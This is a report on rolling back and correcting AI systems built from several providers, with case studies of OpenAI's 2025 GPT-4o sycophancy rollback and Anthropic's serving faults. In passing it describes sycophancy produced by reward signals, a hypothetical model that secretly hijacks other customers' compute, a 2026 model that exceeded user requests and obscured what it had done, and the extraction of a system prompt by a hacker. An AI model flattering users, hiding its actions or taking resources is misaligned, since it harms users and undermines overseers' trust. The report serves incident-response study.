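# Rolling back and correcting AI systems built from several providers, open weights and derivatives

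## What rolling back an AI system means

In software engineering, a rollback returns a program, or one component of it, to an earlier version that its operators believe is sound. It is often the quickest way to respond to a bad update, because nobody has to understand the fault first. AI companies use the word in the same sense when they replace a new model with its predecessor. But many AI products combine models from several companies with software from many more, and a fault in any part can affect the product's users. Because no single party controls all the parts, none can roll back the whole product alone.

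### The parts and who controls them

An AI product that handles text is built around a language model. The model's *weights*, a very large set of learned numbers, determine how it responds to an input. The organisation that develops and supplies the model is its *provider*. Some providers keep the weights on machines they control and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive responses. Others publish *open weights*, which anyone can download and run. A *host* is a company that serves a model to customers, whether or not it made the model, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses models in its own product or work.

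The *serving stack* sits between a request and the weights. It consists of routing rules, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), filters that block or rewrite text, the software that runs the model, and the chips. Changes to the stack can alter a product's behaviour while the model's name stays the same. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and can reduce accuracy.

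Deployers and hobbyists also make *derivatives*, which are models made from other models. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They can also merge the weights of several models, compress a model, or train a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. A model's *lineage* is the record of which models it came from. AI systems also depend on ordinary software packages, each of which depends on others. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects and counted 11,508 packages behind it, with about 392 million lines of code. Their stack includes the software for collecting data and training models, so a business that only uses models would depend on less code, but still far more than its staff could read.

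From here on, this report uses the invented example of a clinic whose assistant answers routine messages from patients, books appointments and passes everything else to staff. The assistant sends 50% of requests to closed model A through its maker's API, 30% to closed model B through a cloud host, and 20% to an open-weight model that the clinic has fine-tuned and runs on its own servers. All requests pass through an open-source *gateway*, a program that routes each one to a model. The gateway can also perform *failover*, switching requests to another model or host when the first is faulty or unavailable.

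| Part | Who can change it | What the clinic can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (50%) | Its provider | Stop sending requests to it |
| Model B (30%) | Its provider makes the versions; the cloud host serves them | Stop sending requests to it |
| Fine-tuned open model (20%) | The clinic, for its own copy | Restore an earlier copy, retrain it or switch it off |
| Gateway (100%) | Its maintainers publish versions; the clinic installs them | Reinstall an older version |
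| Prompts, filters and patient data | The clinic | Restore them from a backup |

The top two rows are examples of what Cesarano and Monperrus call the versioning gap. When a provider replaces a model behind an API, the customer can roll back its own prompts and filters but cannot restore the model they were tuned for. Cesarano and Monperrus have in mind a provider that offers no choice of version. Some providers do offer *snapshots*, which are fixed versions usually named by date, alongside an *alias*, a general name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. A customer who requests a particular version is *pinning* it, which helps as long as the provider keeps serving that version.

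Even the parts that the clinic owns cannot safely be rolled back one at a time. A common form of fine-tuning leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, which works properly only with that exact model. A search index likewise works only with the model that encoded its documents. If the clinic restores last month's base model but keeps this month's adapter, it creates an untested combination, and Cesarano and Monperrus found no tool that would prevent this.

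No one can see the whole system either. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot much like the clinic's, in which each party typically sees and controls only what it manages. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how the response to an incident that spans several layers stalls while each supplier blames another. To prevent this, CoSAI proposes naming exactly one accountable party for each component. If an attacker's message tricks a chatbot into exposing customer records, for instance, the model's provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such tricks, and the application's developer for letting the chatbot reach the records. This settles who is responsible for a repair but gives no one new powers, so the clinic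 may be accountable to its patients for every answer and still be unable to change model A.

### One fault, five responses

Suppose the provider of model A releases a new version on a Monday, and patients who have missed a tablet start getting advice from A to take two the next day. The clinic handles 1,000 messages a day, so 500 go to A.

The clinic's first step is *containment*, which limits the harm from a fault before anyone corrects it. The clinic can set the gateway to send model A's half of the traffic to model B, which then carries 80%, or to hold every message about medicines for a nurse. Model A remains as faulty as before for the clinic and for everyone else who uses it.

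Only the provider can perform a *rollback*, which here means returning A to Friday's version. A rollback is one kind of *correction*, which is any change that removes or reduces a fault. The provider might instead issue a *patch*, a small update that repairs the existing model, or add a filter that blocks advice on doses.

*Withdrawal* means that the provider stops supplying the faulty version. *Recall* concerns copies already supplied, and means getting them returned, disabled or taken out of service. For model A the distinction hardly matters, since customers hold no copies. It matters a great deal if the same fault lies in the open-weight model. Its publisher can take down the download page within minutes, and the clinic's server will go on answering 200 messages a day until someone at the clinic switches it off. (EU law defines withdrawal and recall more narrowly.)

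One act can fall under two of these headings. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists a return to a prior model under both containment and eradication, the removal of the cause. On Monday night the provider may restore Friday's version to stop the harm, which is containment. It must investigate before it can know whether this also removed the cause, because the old version may have had the same fault and shown it less often.

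### The incident-response cycle

The fullest early treatment of these choices for AI is by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They had catastrophic risks in mind, such as help with designing a pathogen, and wanted developers of the most capable models to have a plan for dangers that pre-release testing misses or that appear only later, when users find ways to extend a model's abilities. Their cycle has four stages, which also suit the clinic's smaller trouble:

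1. In *preparation*, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who may order a shutdown, and agrees fallbacks with customers. Playbooks and exercises belong here.
2. In *monitoring and analysis*, it gathers test results, user reports and records of the model's inputs and outputs, and separates real incidents from false alarms.
3. In *execution*, it judges the severity, alerts the authorities and other companies where necessary, applies a correction, and moves critical customers to their fallbacks.
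4. In *recovery and follow-up*, it repairs and tests the model, decides whether to restore service, notifies customers, and looks for the root cause.

O'Brien and colleagues took the pattern from a 2012 guide to computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2025, NIST replaced that guide with Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), but it has not settled how far the new guide applies to AI. Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked the audience about this in *AI Incident Management*, presented at a workshop in May 2026, and proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction. The clinic's wrong doses would fall under malfunction.

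O'Brien and colleagues set out five groups of corrections for the execution stage. A developer can restrict users, by blocking some or admitting only those it has approved. It can limit how often people use the model, for instance by capping prompts per hour. It can restrict capabilities, by filtering outputs, shortening the text the model can take in at once, or trying to train away a dangerous skill. It can restrict uses, for example by prohibiting high-stakes applications or cutting off the model's access to other software. Finally, it can shut the model down, which ranges from removing it from the market to destroying it.

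Developers are meant to combine these. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company finds that people are running hostile campaigns with automated agents built on its model. It restores an old cap on prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance, so a clinic on that list would notice no change. The company lifts the cap some months later, after identifying the culprits.

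Shutdown is harder on customers because it can break whatever they have built on the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before much else depended on either. They worry that companies would hesitate to shut down models used in many other products, so they want contracts to require a fallback to a previous model, software without AI, or human staff.

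Falling back to a previous model is risky without evidence that the older version is sound, because it may have the same problem. The framework accounts for this by letting full removal from the market include earlier versions when nobody knows whether they share the problem. In another scenario, a model secretly hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power, and its developer refuses to reinstate any earlier version until it has tested that version for the same tendency.

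The framework applies only to models behind an interface, where the developer or another upstream party controls access, as the paper states on its first page. For openly released models, it describes the restrictions as "largely unenforceable". In the clinic's case, the framework covers model A, which handles half of the traffic. It also covers model B, which handles 30%, provided that the cloud host cooperates, and the paper calls for developers to bind partners who hold the weights to comply with corrections. The last 20% goes to an open model that the clinic runs on its own machines, which the framework doesn't cover. An appendix suggests that cloud companies could help to shut down harmful open models, but only those on rented machines.

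### What an old version does not restore

Suppose the clinic notices the wrong advice on Wednesday evening, and the provider restores Friday's version of model A within the hour. By then, A has answered about 1,500 messages, and some of the patients who received its answers have already taken a double dose.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever wants it back must be able to restore it without another person's intervention, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi devised this test for single actions by AI agents, which are programs that use other software on a person's behalf, but it also fits a model update. The clinic meets none of these conditions with model A, because it has no copy of Friday's version, it needs the provider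 to restore it, and its patients have read the answers.

Restoring records can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer make legitimate changes, and then tried several ways of undoing the first edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file recovered the original text but erased the second writer's work every time. A merge that compared the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and set the conflict aside for later when they overlapped. The tests were small and artificial, but the clinic would have the same problem if it restored Friday's appointment book to remove the assistant's mistaken bookings, because it would also lose every booking the receptionists had made since.

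For effects outside the system, the best available remedy is often compensation, a further action that makes up for the earlier one. The clinic can telephone the affected patients, but it has to identify them first. If its gateway kept no log of which model answered which message, it must check all 3,000 messages from the three days instead of A's 1,500. Such logs seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that in the vast majority of systems, an operator who discovered a bad record could not establish which decisions were based on it.

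Leaks are worse because compensation cannot make anyone forget. If the assistant has sent one patient's test results to another, restoring the clinic's database from a backup does not change what the second patient knows. Similarly, when a publisher replaces a faulty model file on its download page, this does not change the copies people already have or the derivatives they have made from them.

Restoring the weights is only one part of a rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a complete recovery package may need: the earlier configuration, the matching versions of tools and APIs, the routing settings, and the steps for converting stored memory to the older format. If the clinic restores model A but forgets the routing settings, the model will receive no messages.

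### Four questions for every case

An announcement that a company has "rolled back" a model leaves most of this unspecified. The answers to four questions supply the missing details, whether the rollback follows an accident, is part of an experiment or is required by law.

*Who could act?* refers to whoever had the technical ability to act, which may be someone other than the party that the law or a contract holds responsible. For model A, only the provider could correct the fault, and the clinic could only stop using the model.

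The provider's rollback reached every customer who used the alias. It did not reach customers who had pinned the faulty version, and it could not change a derivative that someone had trained on A's outputs.

How long the rollback took depends on when you start counting. The provider needed an hour after the clinic reported the problem, but patients had been receiving bad advice for three days.

An honest account of what remained after a rollback includes what nobody could check. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, says any claim of recovery should state which descendants of the faulty item have been repaired and tested, which remain out of reach, and what is still uncertain. The clinic's account would have to include the patients it could not reach by telephone.

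## Two rollbacks by the provider: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

A fault is easiest to correct while only the provider holds the model, as with model A in the clinic's example, because there are no copies to track down and one company can replace the faulty part for every customer. OpenAI was in this position in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT users. It restored the previous version in about four days. Anthropic was in the same position that August, when three faults began to degrade some answers from its Claude models. Nothing was wrong with the models themselves, but Anthropic needed six weeks to finish the repairs.

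### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to please its user instead of giving honest or sensible advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from 29 April 2025, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model by repeating the last part of its training. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which several *reward signals* score the model's responses and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes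 that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further.

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these reports against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

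The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reported a more specific warning. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but if the newspaper's sources are right, the testers had named the problem before the launch.

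An A/B test is often the first step of a *staged release*, in which a provider gives a new version to a few users and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. This works only if the provider measures the right thing in the first group. Four employees told the reporters that users in the test preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Flattery may well have raised both figures. If so, a longer trial with the same measures would have made the update look even better.

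### Four days to the previous version

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring user feedback and its own data, and by Sunday it had decided to roll back the release.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which takes far less time than replacing a model. It did not announce the wording, but according to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its instructions before and after the change. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who blamed the original system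 message and said the company had "found an antidote". The new prompt was only a partial correction because the update had also included new weights, as the newsletter Interconnects pointed out.

The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. OpenAI says it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version by Tuesday morning and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

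The version OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, had the same fault in a milder form. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included GG, and that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Because a rollback removes an update's improvements along with its faults, the company had to decide how much sycophancy to accept to keep those gains. ChatGPT's default model became markedly less validating only in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Correcting the April update therefore took four days, while correcting the fault that had begun in March took more than four months.

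None of this changed the advice people had already received. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and one of them wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but do not say which version each person used, so nobody can use these cases to measure the harm from HH alone.

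### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and flaws in personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

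OpenAI has since acted on at least some of this. In June 2025 it rolled back a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more problematic content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In September 2026 it decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. Internal tests had found that the model went beyond what users had asked for and obscured what it had done, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI had promised that this kind of fault would block a launch.

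OpenAI now also publishes the drawbacks of smaller updates. On 29 October 2026 it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI disclosed in the accompanying safety document that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of its measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The model's score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI released the update anyway and gave no comparative figures for flattery, so readers can't tell how much it fell.

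Staged releases have become more complex too. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT to new versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026, its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product kept the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). It should be easier for a provider to return to an older version that is still running.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own API and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so Anthropic has to check that the same weights produce equally good answers on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three ways this failed at the same time.

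Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, take in a million tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and had set up separate servers for this. From 5 August, a routing fault sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, and these requests got worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why the servers handled short requests badly. On 29 August it made a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, which sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them.

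About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even if the share of misrouted requests had stayed at 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages, each with the same independent risk, would have had about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that the server that handles one message will probably handle the follow-ups too. Anthropic corrected the routing rules and began deploying the fix on 4 September.

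On 25 August, a change meant to speed up the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API introduced a configuration fault. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Anthropic's largest models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected.

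The compiler fault was harder to find because an earlier workaround had hidden it. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most likely token from the candidates, and added the workaround. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two nearly equal probabilities can tie at 16 bits and differ at 32, so different steps could rank the tokens differently, and the most likely one was sometimes lost.

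In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic rewrote this code to remove the mismatch. It also took out the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been masking a bug in another operation, approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. This search is supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Suppose the clinic's assistant has written "take", and "one" has a 95% probability of being the next word. If the search misses "one", the program must choose from the remaining 5%, which may include "two".

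The bug appeared or disappeared depending on conditions that should not have mattered, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug only in its small model Haiku 3.5, where it rolled back the new code on 4 September. On 12 September it did the same for Opus 3, where users' complaints were consistent with the bug. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model. It then switched to an exact search, which is slightly less efficient. Here too, Anthropic does not report what share of requests was affected.

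### One model on three services

The configuration and compiler faults affected only Anthropic's own service. The routing fault reached all three services, but very unequally.

| Service | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Routing fix complete |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | By 16 September |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at peak | By 18 September |
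| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% of requests, 27 August to 16 September | By 16 September |

At peak rates, a request on Anthropic's own service was about 90 times as likely to be misrouted as one on Bedrock. On Vertex AI, the fault affected fewer than four requests in a million, but that figure is a three-week average rather than a peak. A business that had known this on 31 August could have avoided nearly all the misrouting, while keeping the same model, by moving its Sonnet 4 traffic from Anthropic's API to Bedrock.

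Customers had no such information at the time. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that the routing fault had lasted from 5 August to 4 September and that a fix was out. By the postmortem's dates, Anthropic may have needed another week to finish the rollout on its own service, and Bedrock did not get the fix until 18 September, two weeks after the first deployment. The postmortem is dated 17 September, so the Bedrock date must be either a forecast or a later edit. The log lists only Anthropic's own products as affected, so a Bedrock customer who relied on it would have had no reason to check.

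### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The decline had escaped its usual checks, which are benchmarks, safety tests, trials by engineers and a first release to a small "canary" group. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss it. The mistakes were also hard to detect because few requests were affected. In mid-August, only about eight in every 1,000 live Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, and Anthropic's test scores already varied too much to show so small an effect.

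The complaints were hard to interpret because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They restrict when engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests. It also said it would continuously test quality on its live systems and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

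OpenAI built something similar that October, after users complained that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. The team found no single large fault behind the complaints. They tested every type of hardware in use, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. Codex had also occasionally switched languages mid-sentence, much as Claude had, and the team traced this to a bug in how it restricted the choice of tokens, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

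### Replacing weights and repairing a serving stack

OpenAI had a simpler problem than Anthropic. The new weights and prompt had changed the default model for everyone, users noticed within hours, and OpenAI had a complete earlier version to restore. The hard part was deciding to roll back, which meant going against the A/B results and then giving up the update's improvements.

Restoring an older model would not have solved Anthropic's problem, because the weights were not at fault. For the same reason, customers who had pinned a fixed version of Sonnet 4 also got bad answers. Anthropic fixed the configuration fault by rolling back a setting, but it had to repair the routing rules and deploy the repair on three services. For the compiler fault, it rolled back the new code one model at a time. The permanent fix for that fault changed Claude's behaviour slightly, so Anthropic advises that a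 few customers may want to readjust one of their sampling settings.

The two companies also needed different amounts of evidence before they reverted a change. OpenAI kept its update through two days of complaints while it gathered data. Anthropic rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 without confirming that the bug affected that model. That rollback had little downside, since the older code had run for months and users lost nothing they would notice. OpenAI had to give up improvements that it valued, which may be why it went back only one version.

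Neither company could take back what its model had already written. Anthropic's postmortem gives customers no way to tell which past answers came from a misconfigured server, so a programmer who used Claude Code in late August would have had to recheck all the code from that period.

### Two further accounts from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic traced another month of complaints to changes in Claude Code, the program that sits between the user and the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how long the model reasons by default, and it reversed this on 7 April because users preferred better answers to faster ones. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a session once the user had left it idle for over an hour. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of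 why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the results on one coding test by 3%, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

Customers who used the API directly, as the clinic does, were unaffected. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised that any change that might make the model less capable would have a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before wider release.

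A case at OpenAI shows how a fault can outlast the model it started in. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward signal gave higher scores to metaphors that mentioned creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The pattern also spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI used some of the model's outputs to train later models.

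In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI could not correct that model by restoring an older one, so it added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. A more serious fault could persist in the same way if a company trains its next model on a faulty model's outputs, because rolling back the faulty model does not change the next one.

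## What a model's version name guarantees

OpenAI and Anthropic could undo their 2025 updates because they still had the earlier versions. A customer can return to an older version on its own only if it has a name for that version and the provider still serves requests to that name. Providers make very different promises about what their version names guarantee, and outsiders can check few of those promises.

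### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

Every request to a model API names either a fixed snapshot or an alias, which the provider can redirect. The *Change Log* of the Chinese company DeepSeek lists ten versions behind the alias "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and December 2025, and an eleventh from April 2026. Customers did not have to change their code for any of them. Some updates fixed problems. V3.1-Terminus, released on 22 September 2025, reduced the stray characters and the mixing of Chinese and English that users had reported in V3.1. A week later DeepSeek redirected the alias to an experimental model, so customers who preferred Terminus could no longer get it through "deepseek-chat".

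DeepSeek scheduled that name for discontinuation on 24 July 2026. Its newer names look more specific, but the models behind them can also change. In July, DeepSeek put a retrained model behind "deepseek-v4-flash", and in September it began routing the same name to V4.1 Flash as a temporary measure for customers who had not yet switched.

Customers can't always tell an alias from its name. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation and releases any updated model under a new name. Anthropic promises to keep each snapshot's weights fixed, but it may still change the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the code that picks each token.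 Pinning a name therefore doesn't protect customers against serving faults like those of August 2025.

Snapshots also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and three months' notice for the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, without explaining the difference. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they came from, so a deployer can lose its own derivative too.

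Requests to an OpenAI model fail after its shutdown date. Google planned to redirect requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Redirection keeps a product running, but on a model that the product's owner may never have tested. A failed request at least alerts the owner, and a gateway can respond by switching to a chosen fallback.

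The time available to return to an earlier model can be very short. Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* announced that the company would move its "-latest" alias to the new model on 6 March 2026 and discontinue the old model on 9 March. Customers who disliked the new model could still request the old one by name for three days.

Another host sometimes keeps a version available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. The clinic could have used those months to test a replacement if it already had an account with Amazon.

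### When a safety claim becomes unbound

A security warning for ordinary software can name the exact versions it applies to, and anyone can check whether they have one. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that claims about hosted AI models can't be tied to exact, checkable versions in this way, and they define what is missing.

An *identifier*, *i*, is a model's name. A *configuration*, *s*, is everything that could materially affect the answers, including the weights and the whole serving stack. A *resolution*, *r*, maps each identifier to a configuration, or to ⊥ (nothing) if the name doesn't work. The result may depend on the circumstances of the request, *c*, such as its date, the user's region or the type of account, so it is written *r*(*i*; *c*). A *context*, *C*, is a set of possible values of *c*. The resolution is *stable*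 for *i* over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*.

A safety claim is *bound* if the model's version name refers to the same system throughout the context in which people will rely on the claim, and the name still leads to a working system. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*.

Suppose that on 1 March the clinic asks "model-a" 200 questions about missed tablets, and no answer recommends a double dose. The clinic plans to rely on this result until the end of June. On 10 April the provider points the name at a new snapshot, so that:

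- *r*("model-a"; 1 March) = *s*₁
- *r*("model-a"; 1 May) = *s*₂

The claim is bound if *C* covers only March, and unbound if *C* runs from March to June. The test result is still true of *s*₁, and a similar result might hold for *s*₂, but the clinic can't tell from the name whether it does. If the clinic repeats the test in May and one answer recommends a double dose, it won't know whether the model has changed or the first test was too small to catch the fault. It also can't ask the provider to restore the model it tested unless somebody recorded which snapshot that was.

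Pinning a snapshot would have kept the weights the same. But the configuration also includes the provider's filter for medical advice. If the provider had also loosened that filter on 10 April, the claim would have become unbound even for the pinned name.

This can happen even when the provider hides nothing. Ristea and Mavroudis attribute most such failures to routine maintenance, gradual releases and differences between regions. They cite the GPT-4o rollback, during which the model's name never changed, and reports from December 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States demanded action, but it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to correct the problem.

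### The fingerprint experiment

Since November 2023, some OpenAI API responses have included *system_fingerprint*, a more detailed identifier than the model name. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), it identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced the response. The identifier would change if the customer altered the request, or if OpenAI updated its infrastructure, which it expected to do "a few times a year".

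Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests, collecting 11,600 responses per name, or 69,600 in all. They used one account and one internet address in the United States, fixed the random seed, and set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to zero. Since only the time varied on their side, they could attribute any change in the code to OpenAI's systems.

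| Name requested | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |

Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 codes in two months. A customer who followed OpenAI's advice and treated each new code as a sign of change would have had frequent alarms. A developer had earlier reported the problem in the OpenAI forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, after four calls to one GPT-3.5 model name returned two codes.

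The codes did carry some information. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation saying the alias pointed to that snapshot. The three GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with one another, so a customer with a catalogue of codes could probably have noticed if OpenAI had moved the alias to a different snapshot.

However, a new code shows only that OpenAI's label for the backend has changed, not that the model behaves differently. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and many differently labelled servers may have been running side by side, so 223 codes need not mean 223 updates. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the codes without comparing the answers that came with them. They conclude that none of the six names resolved stably enough, but they define a resolution as unstable only if the configurations are *materially*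 different, which the codes can't show. The experiment does show that the code is useless as a fixed reference. OpenAI now marks it as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses API.

### What nine providers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much providers reveal about changes made after release. Its Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions for providers, such as whether customers can pin a version and how much notice they get before the provider retires it. Most answers earn zero or one point, some earn up to three, and the maximum score is 37.

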